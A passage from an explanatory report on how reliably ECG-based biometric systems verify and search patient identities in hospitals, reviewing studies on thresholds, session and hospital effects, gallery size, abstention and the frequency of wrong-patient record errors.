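A larger risk is that scores shift when the recordings change. Brümmer and colleagues tested a voice system on three sets of recordings, one of them very clean speech. On the clean speech, the system separated speakers almost perfectly, with an EER of about 0.1%. But the adjustment that turned its scores into decisions did not fit these recordings, and for some proportions of genuine and impostor claims the system made more errors than it would have by ignoring the voices and always giving the likelier answer.

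*Benchmarking Quality-Dependent and Cost-Sensitive Score-Level Multimodal Biometric Fusion Algorithms* (2021) describes a comparison in which participants had to supply a threshold from development data, and the organisers judged each system by the average of its FAR and FRR at that threshold. A system with a very low EER could still get a poor result if its threshold was badly estimated.

Brümmer and colleagues object to choosing a threshold by fixing the FAR at all. A threshold set this way gives exactly the chosen FAR only on the data used to set it, and the choice conceals assumptions about how common wrong claims are and how harmful each type of error is. They prefer to convert each score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is for a same-person pair than for a different-person pair. The user then sets the threshold from the proportion of wrong claims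 and the harm from each type of error. This conversion also needs representative data, so it can fail in the same way when the recordings change.

### Limits for computer log-in

The best-known limits on these error rates apply to people logging in to computer systems. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules for government online services. The final version, SP 800-63B-4, published in July 2025, requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. According to Fallahi and colleagues, NIST's earlier guidelines allowed a false match rate of up to 1 in 1,000.

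The limit on false matches applies to every demographic group, including groups defined by sex or skin tone where these affect performance. Because using a different threshold for each group is impractical, the system needs one fixed threshold that is strict enough for the group with the most false matches.

At an FAR of 1 in 10,000, the ASUGI network rejects 18.0% of correct claims, more than three times the recommended maximum.

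Log-in systems can favour a low false match rate because false rejections do little harm there. Temoshok and colleagues point out that a rejected user can often repeat the measurement or log in another way. The rules always require a non-biometric alternative, and they allow biometrics only together with a physical device such as a security key. They also require systems to slow down or block further attempts after repeated failures.

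When a hospital uses the system to check labels and it rejects a correctly labelled ECG, staff have to investigate, and the patient may already have left. Another recording may not help if the patient's heart has changed. The right threshold for a hospital depends on how often mix-ups happen and on the consequences of each type of error.

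## How much do the error rates depend on who is tested, when and where?

Error rates depend on the patients, the time between their recordings and the hospital. At an FAR of 0.1%, one trained network falsely rejected 3.3% of correct claims on ECGs from its home hospital and 27.9% on ECGs from a hospital in Atlanta. Error rates also depend on how researchers divide recordings between training and testing, and a careless division can give near-perfect error rates that no hospital would see in use.

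### Telling sessions apart instead of people

A recording session is one occasion when somebody attaches the sensors and records a signal. Researchers have often cut one session per person into pieces and compared the pieces with one another.

If a nurse places one chest electrode two centimetres too low, every heartbeat in that recording has the same slight distortion. The patient's posture, the contact between skin and electrode, and the machine's electrical noise leave similar marks. In a single-session test, all the segments from one patient share these marks, and no other patient's segments have them. A network that recognised sessions perfectly, and nothing about hearts, would therefore have an EER of 0% in this test but do no better than chance on the patient's next visit.

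A hospital that checks labels usually compares a new ECG with one from an earlier visit, so it needs error rates measured across sessions. In *ECG Biometric Recognition*, Melzi, Tolosana and Vera-Rodriguez (2022) published an early benchmark comparing error rates within a single session and across sessions. They trained one system on ECGs from a Madrid hospital and tested it both ways on several collections.

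| Collection | EER within a session | EER across sessions | Average gap between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB, 12 leads | 0.14% | 2.06% | 23 days |
| PTB, one lead | 0.42% | 5.12% | 23 days |
| Madrid, 12 leads | 1.28% | 1.97% | 566 days |
| Madrid, one lead | 3.27% | 5.55% | 566 days |
| ECG-ID, one lead | 1.52% | 0.15% | same day |

On PTB the EER rose about fifteenfold with twelve leads and twelvefold with one, but on the Madrid ECGs it rose by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7. The Madrid ratio is more reliable because that test had more than 5,000 patients. The PTB test had 113, so one false rejection changed the FRR by almost a percentage point.

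The Madrid ratio probably understates the effect of a new session. Melzi and colleagues used summaries of ten heartbeats for comparisons within a session, but summaries of whole recordings, which remove more noise, for comparisons across sessions. On ECG-ID, where both sessions fell on the same day, the cleaner summaries probably explain why the EER was lower across sessions than within one.

Thiebaud and colleagues tested the session effect on harder recordings, using ECGs from 1,651 adults who pedalled an exercise bicycle to their limit at a Marseille hospital between 2010 and 2024. Only 128 took the test more than once, with a median of 346 days between sessions. They put 64 of these people in the training set and kept the other 64 for testing. When their best system compared single heartbeats, its EER was 1.0% within a session and 5.6% across sessions.

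That system averages the scores of eight separate networks, one for each of eight leads. Thiebaud and colleagues also trained one network that received all eight leads at once. Within a session its EER was 1.7%, close to that of the eight-network system. Across sessions its EER rose to 16.4%, worse than the 13.5% from a network that used one lead alone.

Their explanation is that the relationship between leads depends on where the electrodes are placed that day. A network that receives all the leads together can learn this placement, while a network that receives only one lead lacks this information. This fits the results, but averaging eight networks also cancels some random error, so electrode placement may not account for the whole gap. The training data probably also raised the error rates, because so few training patients had a repeat session that the network had little chance to learn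 which features change between visits.

### Testing on patients from the training set

Results can be too optimistic even when researchers train and test on separate sessions. Many train a classifier on each person's first session and test it on the second. The network has then been trained to separate exactly these people, so its result does not carry over to new patients. Thiebaud and colleagues note that search results from such studies easily reach 99% or more. They cite a survey of 21 studies with 32 results, only five of which came from verification across sessions.

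In *Advances in electrocardiogram signal analytics for person identification*, Balkheer, Ragab and colleagues (2026) took 60 heartbeats from the ECG of each of 48 people in the MIT-BIH collection, trained a classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. The classifier could only identify people in its training set, and each person had a single recording, so the training and test heartbeats came from the same people and the same sessions.

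Both kinds of overlap should have raised test accuracy, yet the classifier identified the right person for 78.1% of test heartbeats, against 95.0% of training heartbeats. On ECG-ID, which has 90 people, test accuracy was 56.3% and training accuracy was 90.5%. The network had evidently memorised individual heartbeats. Balkheer and colleagues used the training accuracy of 95.0% to compare their method with nine others, which ranked it first, but the test accuracy would have ranked it seventh.

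### Before and after exercise

Exercise changes the rate and shape of heartbeats. In the Marseille tests, the average heart rate rose from 85 beats per minute at rest to 136 at peak effort, and some ECG waves grew while others shrank. A patient arriving at hospital in pain or with a fever may also have a much higher heart rate than in the stored ECG, but no study described here tested such patients.

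*CrossStateECG* (2025) tested a system trained on recordings from one state, rest or just after exercise, and used in the other. A wrist device recorded a single ECG lead from each of 45 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 22, for about five minutes at rest and about two and a half minutes straight after running and climbing stairs.

| Training recordings | Test recordings | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
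| Rest | Rest | 0.00% | 0.12% |
| After exercise | After exercise | 0.00% | 0.28% |
| Rest | After exercise | 1.61% | 13.33% |
| After exercise | Rest | 8.95% | 1.61% |

These FARs are probably based on yes-or-no decisions about identity claims, unlike the one-versus-rest FARs of many classifiers. In all four rows, the reported accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the FAR and FRR, to within rounding, as it would in a test with equal numbers of true and false claims.

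When the system was trained on recordings at rest and tested on recordings from exercise, its errors were mostly false rejections. In the reverse test, they were mostly false acceptances. The AUC was about 99% in both tests, so much of the error may come from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. *CrossStateECG* includes a method for adjusting the threshold to each user, but this evidently did not remove the problem.

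The paper also describes the split as subject-independent, even though the same 45 people supplied both the training and test recordings. Each person's recordings seem to come from a single visit. The 13.33% therefore applies to people the network was trained on, tested on the same day, and results would probably be worse for new people tested on another day.

Thiebaud and colleagues tested patients who were not in the training set and got much better results than *CrossStateECG*. When they compared heartbeats at peak effort with heartbeats at rest from the same session, the EER was 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.8%). Much of the difference may be because their training data included every phase of the exercise test, whereas the *CrossStateECG* network was trained on only one state and tested on the other. They also discarded poor-quality heartbeats, which removed up to 30% of the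 signal, so their figures exclude many of the recordings degraded by exercise.

The time between sessions mattered more than the level of effort. For the same 64 patients, the EER was 7.8% (interval 5.5% to 10.7%) when a heartbeat at peak exercise was compared with one at rest from a different session. It was no lower, at 8.1%, when both heartbeats were recorded at peak exercise in different sessions. Matching the level of effort should have lowered the EER if exercise itself were the main obstacle.

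Older and smaller experiments found larger effects of exertion. Thiebaud and colleagues cite one in which accuracy was about 60% right after exertion, above 90% within a minute and 96% within five minutes. In a hospital, a second ECG after a short rest might therefore resolve some alarms, at least for patients whose heart rate comes down.

### A network from Trieste in Boston and Atlanta

In an April 2026 study, Scagnetto took a network trained on the ASUGI archive in Trieste and ran it on two American collections without retraining it. One had 231,329 ECGs from 63,895 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the other had 385,079 ECGs from 118,756 patients of Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. In all three cities, each patient had at least two ECGs, taken at least 30 days apart.

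| Test data | FRR at FAR 1 in 1,000 | FRR at FAR 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trieste | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Boston | 18.1% | 29.2% |
| Atlanta | 27.9% | 40.0% |

False rejections were more than five times as common in Boston as in Trieste, and more than eight times as common in Atlanta as in Trieste. Moving the network to another hospital explains only part of the difference, because Scagnetto applied his filters for extreme measurements and machine model only to the Trieste data. He could not clean the American collections the same way because they lack comparable measurements and device records.

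The filter for extreme measurements removed 41% of the Trieste patients who had enough ECGs. For example, it excluded ECGs in which the main spike lasted longer than 150 milliseconds, which would remove many patients whose hearts conduct electricity abnormally. The filter for the machine had much less effect, since about 97% of the remaining ECGs already came from that model. The home figure of 3.3% therefore describes patients with fairly ordinary ECGs, while the American figures describe a broader mix. Scagnetto accepts that the study cannot separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of the filter.

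The home figure is also hard to reconcile with Scagnetto's February study. On a test group of the same size from the same archive, the earlier network rejected 9.2% of correct claims at an FAR of 0.1%, or 10.4% at the sampling rate that the April network used. Changes in training or a different way of counting comparisons could account for the improvement, but the main text of the April paper does not discuss it. The explanation does not affect the ranking of the three hospitals, because Scagnetto used the same procedure for all of them.

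Each row of the table has its own threshold, chosen to give the stated FAR on that dataset. A Boston hospital using the Trieste threshold could get quite different error rates, but the study did not test this. One side experiment suggests that settings from one hospital may not suit another. Scagnetto adjusted the Atlanta scores by comparing them with scores from a reference group of 3,000 other patients. When the reference patients came from Atlanta, the share of searches that ranked the right patient first rose from 77.7% to 78.5%. When they came from Trieste, it fell to 74.7%.

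### One to five years between recordings

To isolate the effect of time, Scagnetto paired ECGs taken one, two, three, four or five years apart, give or take three months. He used one pair per patient and the same number of patients for every gap (14,521 in Boston and 14,763 in Atlanta), because a larger gallery is harder to search.

| Gap | Boston: right patient first | Boston: FRR at FAR 1 in 1,000 | Atlanta: right patient first | Atlanta: FRR at FAR 1 in 1,000 |
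|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78.5% | 14.5% | 68.6% | 23.5% |
| 2 years | 74.7% | 17.5% | 64.5% | 27.1% |
| 3 years | 71.6% | 19.5% | 60.5% | 30.5% |
| 4 years | 68.3% | 22.3% | 57.8% | 32.4% |
| 5 years | 64.3% | 25.6% | 55.6% | 34.4% |

The FRR rose by about 11 percentage points in both cities as the time between ECGs increased from one year to five, although Atlanta started from a much higher level. Some of the rise may reflect differences between the patients, since the groups at each interval were not all the same people. Patients with ECGs five years apart had to survive and keep coming back.

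Thiebaud and colleagues also found higher error rates on public collections with longer gaps between sessions. Their EER was 2.1% on PTB (median gap 4 days), 3.9% on CYBHi (104 days) and 10.0% on Heartprint (1,572 days). But CYBHi and Heartprint contain single-lead recordings from the fingers, which are harder to recognise than twelve-lead ECGs at any gap, so the longer gaps explain only part of the increase.

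A hospital can avoid some of this loss by comparing a new ECG with a recent one. Macierzanka and colleagues used a threshold that accepted 6.4% of different-patient pairs. The FRR was about 3.0% when they compared each ECG with the patient's previous one and 13.8% when they compared it with the patient's first. Among outpatients, consecutive ECGs at least a year apart gave an FRR of only 4.3%.

The contrast between 4.3% and 13.8% suggests that the number of years between recordings matters less than how the heart changed during that time. Macierzanka and colleagues show one patient whose ECG changed shape so much within a single day that the system no longer matched the two recordings. They also found that larger changes went with a higher risk of death, so some false rejections may be signs of illness.

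### Patients with abnormal ECGs

Macierzanka and colleagues trained and tested their network on ECGs from the same Boston hospital that supplied Scagnetto's data. Their main test used 2,689,124 same-patient pairs and an equal number of different-patient pairs, from 21,737 patients who were not in the training set. They repeated the test on groups of ECGs with a particular diagnosis, including bundle branch block and atrial fibrillation. In bundle branch block, the electrical signal reaches the left or right side of the heart late, which widens and reshapes the main spike of the ECG. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat chaotically, which makes the rhythm irregular.

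| ECGs tested | Pairs of each kind | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,689,124 | 10.2% | 6.4% |
| Outpatients | 686,844 | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Normal | 7,600 | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 142,147 | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Right bundle branch block | 134,872 | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| Left bundle branch block | 69,962 | 18.8% | 9.9% |

Patients with a left bundle branch block had more than four times the false rejection rate (FRR) of patients with normal ECGs. Macierzanka and colleagues suggest that the block may make different people's spikes look similar, or that it makes the recording more sensitive to electrode placement. Atrial fibrillation mainly disturbs the rhythm, and the shape of the spike can remain distinctive to each patient.

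Each row has its own threshold, which the researchers set on validation ECGs with the same diagnosis. A hospital would probably use one threshold for everybody, which can change the balance between false rejections and false acceptances. In the invented system from the previous section, same-patient scores average 0.60. If patients with a block averaged 0.50 with the same spread, a common threshold of 0.31 would give an FRR of 10.3% for them and 2.7% for other patients, with an FAR of 1.8% for both groups. A separate threshold of 0.275 for patients with a block would cut their FRR to 6.7% but raise their FAR to 4.0%. The table therefore does not give these patients' error rates under a shared threshold.

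The FARs for single diagnoses come from tests in which both ECGs in each different-patient pair were from people with the same condition. If staff mixed up a patient with left bundle branch block and someone with a normal heart, the recordings would usually look less alike, so the system would probably catch the error more often than the 9.9% FAR suggests.

The FRR also varied with the place of care. It was 8.1% when both ECGs in a pair came from outpatient visits, 11.8% when both came from hospital stays, and 14.5% when there was one of each. Mixed pairs are common in label checks, because a newly admitted patient's last ECG may well come from a clinic.

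Including sick patients does not fully explain the Boston network's higher error rates. The Trieste network was not trained on any Boston ECGs, yet its FAR on them was 0.1%, compared with the 6.4% of Macierzanka and colleagues, while its FRR was less than twice as high. The two studies chose their patients differently, but the Trieste network probably separates people better. One possible reason is that Macierzanka and colleagues reduced every ECG to one typical beat before giving it to the network.

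Training on sick patients seems to help. When Macierzanka and colleagues trained a second network on normal ECGs only, it performed worse overall. This is a reason to be cautious about systems built on selected data. Melzi and colleagues, for instance, used only ECGs in sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, which excluded more than half of the 295,649 ECGs in their Madrid archive.

Jekova and Bortolan (2015), in *Personal Verification/Identification via Analysis of the Peripheral ECG Leads*, found that results were not significantly worse for patients with disease than for healthy people. They compared ECGs taken five years apart from 540 Italians aged 65 or over, of whom 147 were healthy, 175 had heart disease and 218 had high blood pressure. They correlated heartbeats directly, without a neural network, and set the thresholds on 98 of the healthy people.

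The two studies define their groups differently, however. Jekova and Bortolan grouped people by medical history, such as a past heart attack, and many such people may have nearly normal ECGs. Macierzanka and colleagues grouped the ECGs themselves by visible abnormality. The correlation method was also too weak to show much. Even on 14 healthy people from PTB, mostly with recordings hours to months apart, it accepted about 10% of false identity claims.

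### Brain and pulse recordings

EEG error rates depend even more on the session. Fallahi and colleagues (2025) found an EER of 6.7% for recordings one day apart and 14.3% for recordings a year apart. In the Marseille ECG study, the EER was 5.6% after a median of almost a year. ECG seems to stay more accurate over time, although the people and conditions were too different for a strict comparison.

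Fallahi and colleagues plotted the EEG embeddings and found that recordings from the same session and the same headset lay close together. Hair growth, small shifts in the sensors, stress and background noise can change a person's EEG from one day to the next. They suggest adding new recordings to a person's stored set after each successful log-in. A second stored session helped, but further ones brought smaller gains. A person could enrol with one headset and log in with another if the training data included people who had used both.

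Larger training sets have reduced the errors since then. Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2026), in *NeuroShield*, trained a network on 28,116 sessions from 15,762 people and tested it on two other collections. After some further training on each collection, its EER was between 0.44 and 8.06 percentage points lower than the best earlier method's. Adding people with several sessions helped more than adding single-session recordings. This supports the explanation from ECG, since a network can learn which features belong to the day and which to the person only from repeat sessions.

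Patel and colleagues describe their small test as the first in people with epilepsy to change what participants see or hear between enrolment and the identity check.

There is little evidence on how PPG identification performs across sessions. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Model for Robust Biometric Authentication* (2025) reports that the accuracy of published PPG systems ranges from about 78% to over 98%, depending on the dataset and the type of session. A session effect could produce such a spread. The study in which laboratory methods failed on students at lectures gives better reason for caution, but it is too small to predict how well a pulse sensor would work in a hospital.

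## What happens when the system searches a whole database instead of checking one name?

In a search, each comparison with another patient's stored ECG can produce a false match, so even a tiny false match rate (FMR) per comparison can lead to errors in most searches.

### How false matches add up

Suppose a hospital searches N patients, each with one stored ECG, for the owner of an unlabelled recording, and the owner is not among them. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N avoid one with probability (1 − FMR)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

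1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

The formula is standard for face recognition. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) adds that the formula gives approximately N × FMR when the FMR is much smaller than 1/N. The table uses an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

| Patients searched | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
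| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

To bring the chance of any false match down to 1% in a search of 10,000 patients, the hospital would need a false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in a million. The ASUGI network from February already missed 18.0% of true matches at a looser FMR of 1 in 10,000.

The comparisons in a search are not independent, because they all involve the same new recording. An ECG with a common shape resembles many more stored ECGs than a distinctive one does. Suppose 10% of patients have an FMR of 0.09% and the other 90% have one of 0.0011%, which still averages 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 patients stored, nearly every search for someone in the smaller group gives a false match, but only about 10% of the other searches do. Overall, 19% of searches give at least one false match, compared with 63% if the comparisons were independent. The average is still one false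 match per search, but most of the false matches come from searches for the smaller group.

The chance of a false match also depends on who is in the gallery. NIST replaces the single FMR with a separate rate for each pair of groups, such as young women compared with older men, and weights each rate by the number of people in the gallery from the second group. Heart disease probably has a similar effect. ECGs with left bundle branch block gave more false acceptances than normal ones in Boston, so a heart clinic's gallery could produce more false matches for such a patient than a general hospital's gallery of the same size.

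Some face-search programs adjust their scores so that false matches do not become more common as the gallery grows. The formula does not apply to those programs, so testers have to run actual searches to measure the error rates.

### When the owner is in the gallery

A closed-set search names the right person when the owner scores higher than all N − 1 strangers. With same(s) and FAR(s) as defined earlier, and independent comparisons again, the probability of that is

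∫ same(s) × (1 − FAR(s))^(N − 1) ds.

The second factor is the chance that every stranger scores lower than s, the owner's score. The invented system with bell-curve scores and a 2.3% EER would name the right person in about 94% of searches among 100 people, 87% among 1,000 and 77% among 10,000.

### The measured decline

Macierzanka and colleagues ran one search for each of their 21,737 test patients at each gallery size. They also repeated the searches after filtering the gallery by the patient's sex and ten-year age band.

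| ECGs in the gallery | Right ECG first | Right ECG first, filtered by sex and age |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.2% | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 62.6% | 78.4% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| 20,000 | 40.0% | 54.7% |

Each tenfold increase in gallery size lowered the share of searches in which the owner came first by about 17 percentage points. At the threshold the system used for pairs, 6.4% of strangers passed, or about 64 in a gallery of 1,000. The owner still came first in 62.6% of searches because coming first requires only the highest score.

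Filtering by sex alone raised the figure from 40.0% to 43.1%, whereas halving the gallery from 20,000 to 10,000 ECGs raised it to 45.0%. The filter presumably also removed about half the gallery, but it probably helped less because people of the other sex were already easier to tell apart from the patient.

In the April 2026 study, Scagnetto varied the gallery from 500 to 7,000 Atlanta patients, with two to seven ECGs per patient. Every ECG served in turn as the query, and the rest formed the gallery.

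| Patients in the gallery | 2 ECGs each | 4 ECGs each | 7 ECGs each | Average over 2 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75.2% | 89.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |
| 2,000 | 70.6% | 86.5% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| 7,000 | 65.5% | 83.1% | 87.7% | 81.1% |

When one of a patient's ECGs is used as the query, the search can match it only to that patient's remaining recordings, so a patient with two ECGs has one possible match and a patient with seven has six. Having more recordings per patient also adds strangers' ECGs to the gallery, but identification still improves overall, probably because one of the six is likely to come from a time when the patient's heart was in a similar state.

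Many failures have little to do with the size of the database. With two ECGs per patient and 7,000 patients, the correct patient was among the first ten candidates in 75.5% of searches and among the first 200 in 84.5%. Even with 500 patients, the correct patient was outside the first 200 in 8.7% of searches. A few patients with similar ECGs cannot push the correct patient that far down the list, so probably either the patient's ECG had changed or one of the recordings was poor.

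Gallery size also complicates comparisons between hospitals. When Scagnetto searched the whole collections, the right patient came first in 95.1% of searches among 20,716 patients in Trieste, 82.9% among 63,895 in Boston and 68.8% among 118,756 in Atlanta. In a sample of 10,000 Atlanta patients with the same spread of ECGs per patient, the figure was 77.7%, so the larger gallery alone lowered Atlanta's result by about 9 percentage points.

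Verification error rates do not depend on the size of the database. For Boston ECGs taken a year apart, enlarging the database from 14,521 to 32,373 patients lowered the share of correct first matches from 78.5% to 75.8%, but the false rejection rate at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 stayed at 14.5%.

### Why small differences between pairs grow

In 2023 Seják and colleagues tested one network on four collections, first on pairs of ECGs and then in searches where each patient had one stored ECG.

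| Collection | Pairs judged correctly | Right patient first | Patients in the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | 95.8% | 60.3% | 2,127 |
| PTB-XL | 94.3% | 58.3% | 2,111 |
| IKEM (Prague) | 92.1% | 46.0% | 2,127 |
| PTB | 93.1% | 77.0% | 113 |

The pair test used equal numbers of same-patient and different-patient pairs, but a search of 2,127 patients includes one same-patient pair and 2,126 different-patient pairs. If the false acceptance and false rejection rates were equal, a pair accuracy of 95.8% would mean that each search wrongly accepted about 89 other patients, and 92.1% would mean about 168.

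Pair accuracy does not determine the search result. From CODE-15% to PTB-XL, pair accuracy fell 1.5 points and search accuracy fell 2. From PTB-XL to IKEM, pair accuracy fell another 2.2 points, but search accuracy fell 12.3. Pair accuracy depends on how many scores fall on the wrong side of the threshold, while a search depends on the few strangers with the highest scores. PTB had lower pair accuracy than PTB-XL but a much better search result because its gallery was so small.

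Accuracy also falls as the gallery grows in older work without neural networks. Jekova, Krasteva and Schmid (2018), in *Human Identification by Cross-Correlation and Pattern Matching of Personalized Heartbeat*, compared ECGs recorded more than a year apart from emergency patients in Basel. With twelve leads, their method identified 98.4% of people in a gallery of 10 and 87.4% in a gallery of 230. With the single lead that worked best for small galleries, it identified 89.4% in a gallery of 10 and 67.2% in a gallery of 140.

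A hospital may be able to predict the identification rate for its own gallery from a smaller test. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, fitted a two-parameter curve to 476 sets of results, from matching by date of birth to face recognition. When they forecast the rate for a gallery ten times larger, their typical error was 5.1 percentage points. In their example, a method that identifies 99% of people in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a gallery of 10,000.

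The law has been proved only for matching on fixed facts such as a date of birth, so its use for embeddings depends on how well it fits the data. Fitted to the results of Macierzanka and colleagues at 100 and 1,000 ECGs, it predicts about 48% at 10,000 and 45% at 20,000. The measured figures were 45.0% and 40.0%, so both predictions were fairly close but too optimistic.

### When the owner may be missing

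Testers need two measures for an open-set search. The detection and identification rate is the share of known patients whom the system ranks first with a score at or above the threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of unknown people for whom at least one candidate reaches the threshold. Researchers compare systems by their detection and identification rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

Searching a database of 5,000 stored ECGs involves 5,000 comparisons, each of which could produce a false match. To limit false alarms to 1 in 1,000 searches, the false match rate (FMR) per comparison must be about 1 in 5 million.

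Papers on ECGs also use "open-set" in another sense. *Hear the Heartbeat in Phases* uses it for a test on people who were not in the network's training data, and reports that the system matched 94.47% of queries in ECG-ID to the right person. Every query's owner was in the gallery, though, so the system never had to reject anyone.

Tests with real strangers give much weaker results. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Rahmani, 2025) tested 109 people and misclassified 15.6% of unknown people as known and 12.8% of known people as unknown.

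*ECG Identity Authentication in Open-set with Multi-model Pretraining* (2025) reports an FAR that rose to about 40% as the number of strangers increased to ten for every known case. The rise is odd, because FAR is the share of strangers wrongly accepted and should not depend on how many there are. The paper also reports a true negative rate of about 45%, but under the usual definitions the two rates should add up to 100%. It must therefore calculate at least one of them differently, which makes the 40% hard to interpret.

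### A puzzling result from Trieste

Scagnetto's February 2026 study reports an open-set result that is better than its closed-set one.

| | Closed-set test | Open-set test |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery | 52,298 ECGs (all except the query) | 5,000 ECGs |
| Stored ECGs per patient | All the patient's others | One, picked at random |
| Queries | 52,299, all from known patients | 2,000 from known patients, 6,000 from unknown ones |
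| Method | Ranking by cosine similarity | Shortlist by similarity, then a second scoring |
| Right patient found | 81.2% | 97.6%, with the score above the threshold |

The open-set test is harder in one respect, because the correct patient must both rank first and pass a threshold. Its smaller gallery should help, but probably not enough. In Atlanta, a gallery about twelve times smaller added 9 points. The same gain here would give roughly 90%, and storing only one ECG per patient should lower that. The second scoring is unlikely to make up the difference. When Scagnetto tried several such methods in April, the best raised correct first matches from 77.7% to 80.1%.

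The result also conflicts with the same network's verification test, where the stricter FAR cut the share of accepted same-patient pairs from 90.8% to 82.0%. A known patient with one stored ECG should be accepted about as often in the open-set test, or less often if that test's FAR is calculated per search. Yet the open-set figure was 97.6% at both FAR settings, even though one was ten times stricter.

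The paper does not say whether a query could be the same recording as the one stored for that patient. A recording compared with itself scores 1 and passes any threshold, so even a partial overlap would raise the result and make it less sensitive to the limit. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero state that they stored one sample per person and used only the rest as queries.

It is also unclear whether the 97.6% covers all 2,000 known queries or only those whose owner reached the shortlist, and whether the FAR is per search or per comparison. If it is per search, 6,000 unknown queries are too few to test a limit of 1 in 10,000, because that limit allows less than one false alarm among them. The result is therefore a poor guide to how many of Trieste's unlabelled ECGs a search could assign correctly.

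### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when the best candidate is not clearly better than the next. Macierzanka and colleagues subtracted the distance of the closest ECG from that of the second closest. On validation patients, they chose the gap above which 95% of searches were right, then applied that cutoff to the test patients.

| | 100 ECGs in the gallery | 1,000 ECGs in the gallery |
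|---|---|---|
| Searches with a large enough gap | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| Right when the gap was large enough | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Right when the gap was too small | 60.3% | 48.0% |

In 1,000 searches of the larger gallery, the system would answer 289 and get about four wrong. It would abstain in the other 711, even though its first candidate would be right in about 341. Since the answers were more accurate than the intended 95%, requiring a smaller gap would probably have let the system answer more searches.

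Coverage, the share of searches that the system answers, can fall sharply for some patients. For ECGs with atrial fibrillation in a gallery of 1,000, only 129 of 3,093 searches had a large enough gap for the system to answer, and all 129 answers were right.

Scagnetto fitted a small formula on separate patients to turn the two highest scores into an estimated probability that the top candidate was right. The system answered only if this probability was at least 90%.

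| Collection | Searches answered | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Trieste | 88.1% | 0.14% |
| Boston | 58.9% | 1.66% |
| Atlanta | 35.7% | 3.31% |

Adjusting the scores can improve search results. In the sample of 10,000 Atlanta patients, Scagnetto rescaled each score according to how closely the recordings resembled the most similar ones from other people. The system then answered 64.3% of searches with 0.31% errors. With a simpler adjustment that kept the same ranking, it answered 40.7% with 4.1% errors.

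All these abstention tests were closed-set, so none measured how often the system would name somebody for an ECG whose owner is not in the gallery. The Boston searches allow a rough guess. In the gallery of 1,000, the first candidate was wrong in about 8,100 searches, and the gap was large enough for the system to name that candidate in only about 80 of those, or 1%. The rate for missing owners could be higher, because the true owner was probably a close second in some of the 8,100 searches, which kept the gap small.

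## What can each kind of error do to a patient?

In 2014 NHS England warned hospitals about a patient who had an unnecessary procedure, and then a complication, because of another patient's ECG. According to its warning, *Risk of associating ECG records with wrong patients*, someone pressed the "copy" button on an ECG machine instead of the button that starts a recording. The machine reprinted the previous patient's ECG, and staff labelled it with the new patient's details. NHS England found 17 earlier reports of such reprints, going back to January 2008, none of which involved harm.

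A network could have compared the reprint with the new patient's earlier ECGs, if there were any. But if the reprint existed only on paper, a check on digital files entering the archive would have missed it.

### How often mix-ups happen

Nobody seems to have measured how often hospitals file ECGs under the wrong name. Seják and colleagues assumed a rate of 2% in their simulation because their network was about two percentage points less accurate on pairs of ECGs from a Prague hospital's archive than on pairs from the public PTB-XL collection. But they also suggest that the Prague results could be poorer because that archive has more recordings per patient, so the 2% is little more than a guess.

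Researchers have measured error rates for other kinds of hospital record, and the results depend heavily on how they found the errors. Wang and Wolman (2015), in *Significant number of wrong-patient errors in radiology reports*, summarise a search of 1,717,713 imaging examinations at two US hospitals for the phrases "wrong patient" and "incorrect patient". The search found 67 errors, 35 in which staff had filed images under the wrong patient and 32 in which a doctor had dictated a report from the wrong patient's images. Wang and Wolman think this count is probably too low, because the search could find only errors that somebody had noticed and described in those words.

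*Minimizing electronic health record patient-note mismatches*, a 2011 study, estimated how often clinicians wrote a note in the wrong patient's record. Clinicians themselves had discovered only about a tenth of the misplaced notes. If people also noticed only a tenth of misfiled images, the 35 counted in the radiology study would mean about 350 in total.

In *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023) searched 293,039 orders for scans and X-rays for cases where a clinician placed an order, withdrew it and quickly placed it again for a different patient. They found 148, and the hospitals had reported another three cases in which the wrong patient received radiation. Kneifati-Hayek and colleagues calculated that 2% of the errors reached a patient, but the share may be higher because both counts miss errors that nobody noticed.

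The most direct search for misfiled recordings comes from eye research. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) used a network to compare retinal photographs filed under the same identity and flag those that looked out of place. An expert who could not see the network's score examined the blood vessels in each flagged image and decided whether it showed a different eye. Experts checked only flagged images, so the study may have missed some errors. It counted left and right eyes as separate identities, and all the errors it found in one collection, UK Biobank, were confusions of left and right.

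| Source | What went wrong | Errors per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wolman | Images or reports assigned to the wrong patient | 4 |
| Kneifati-Hayek and colleagues | Imaging ordered for the wrong patient | 51.5 |
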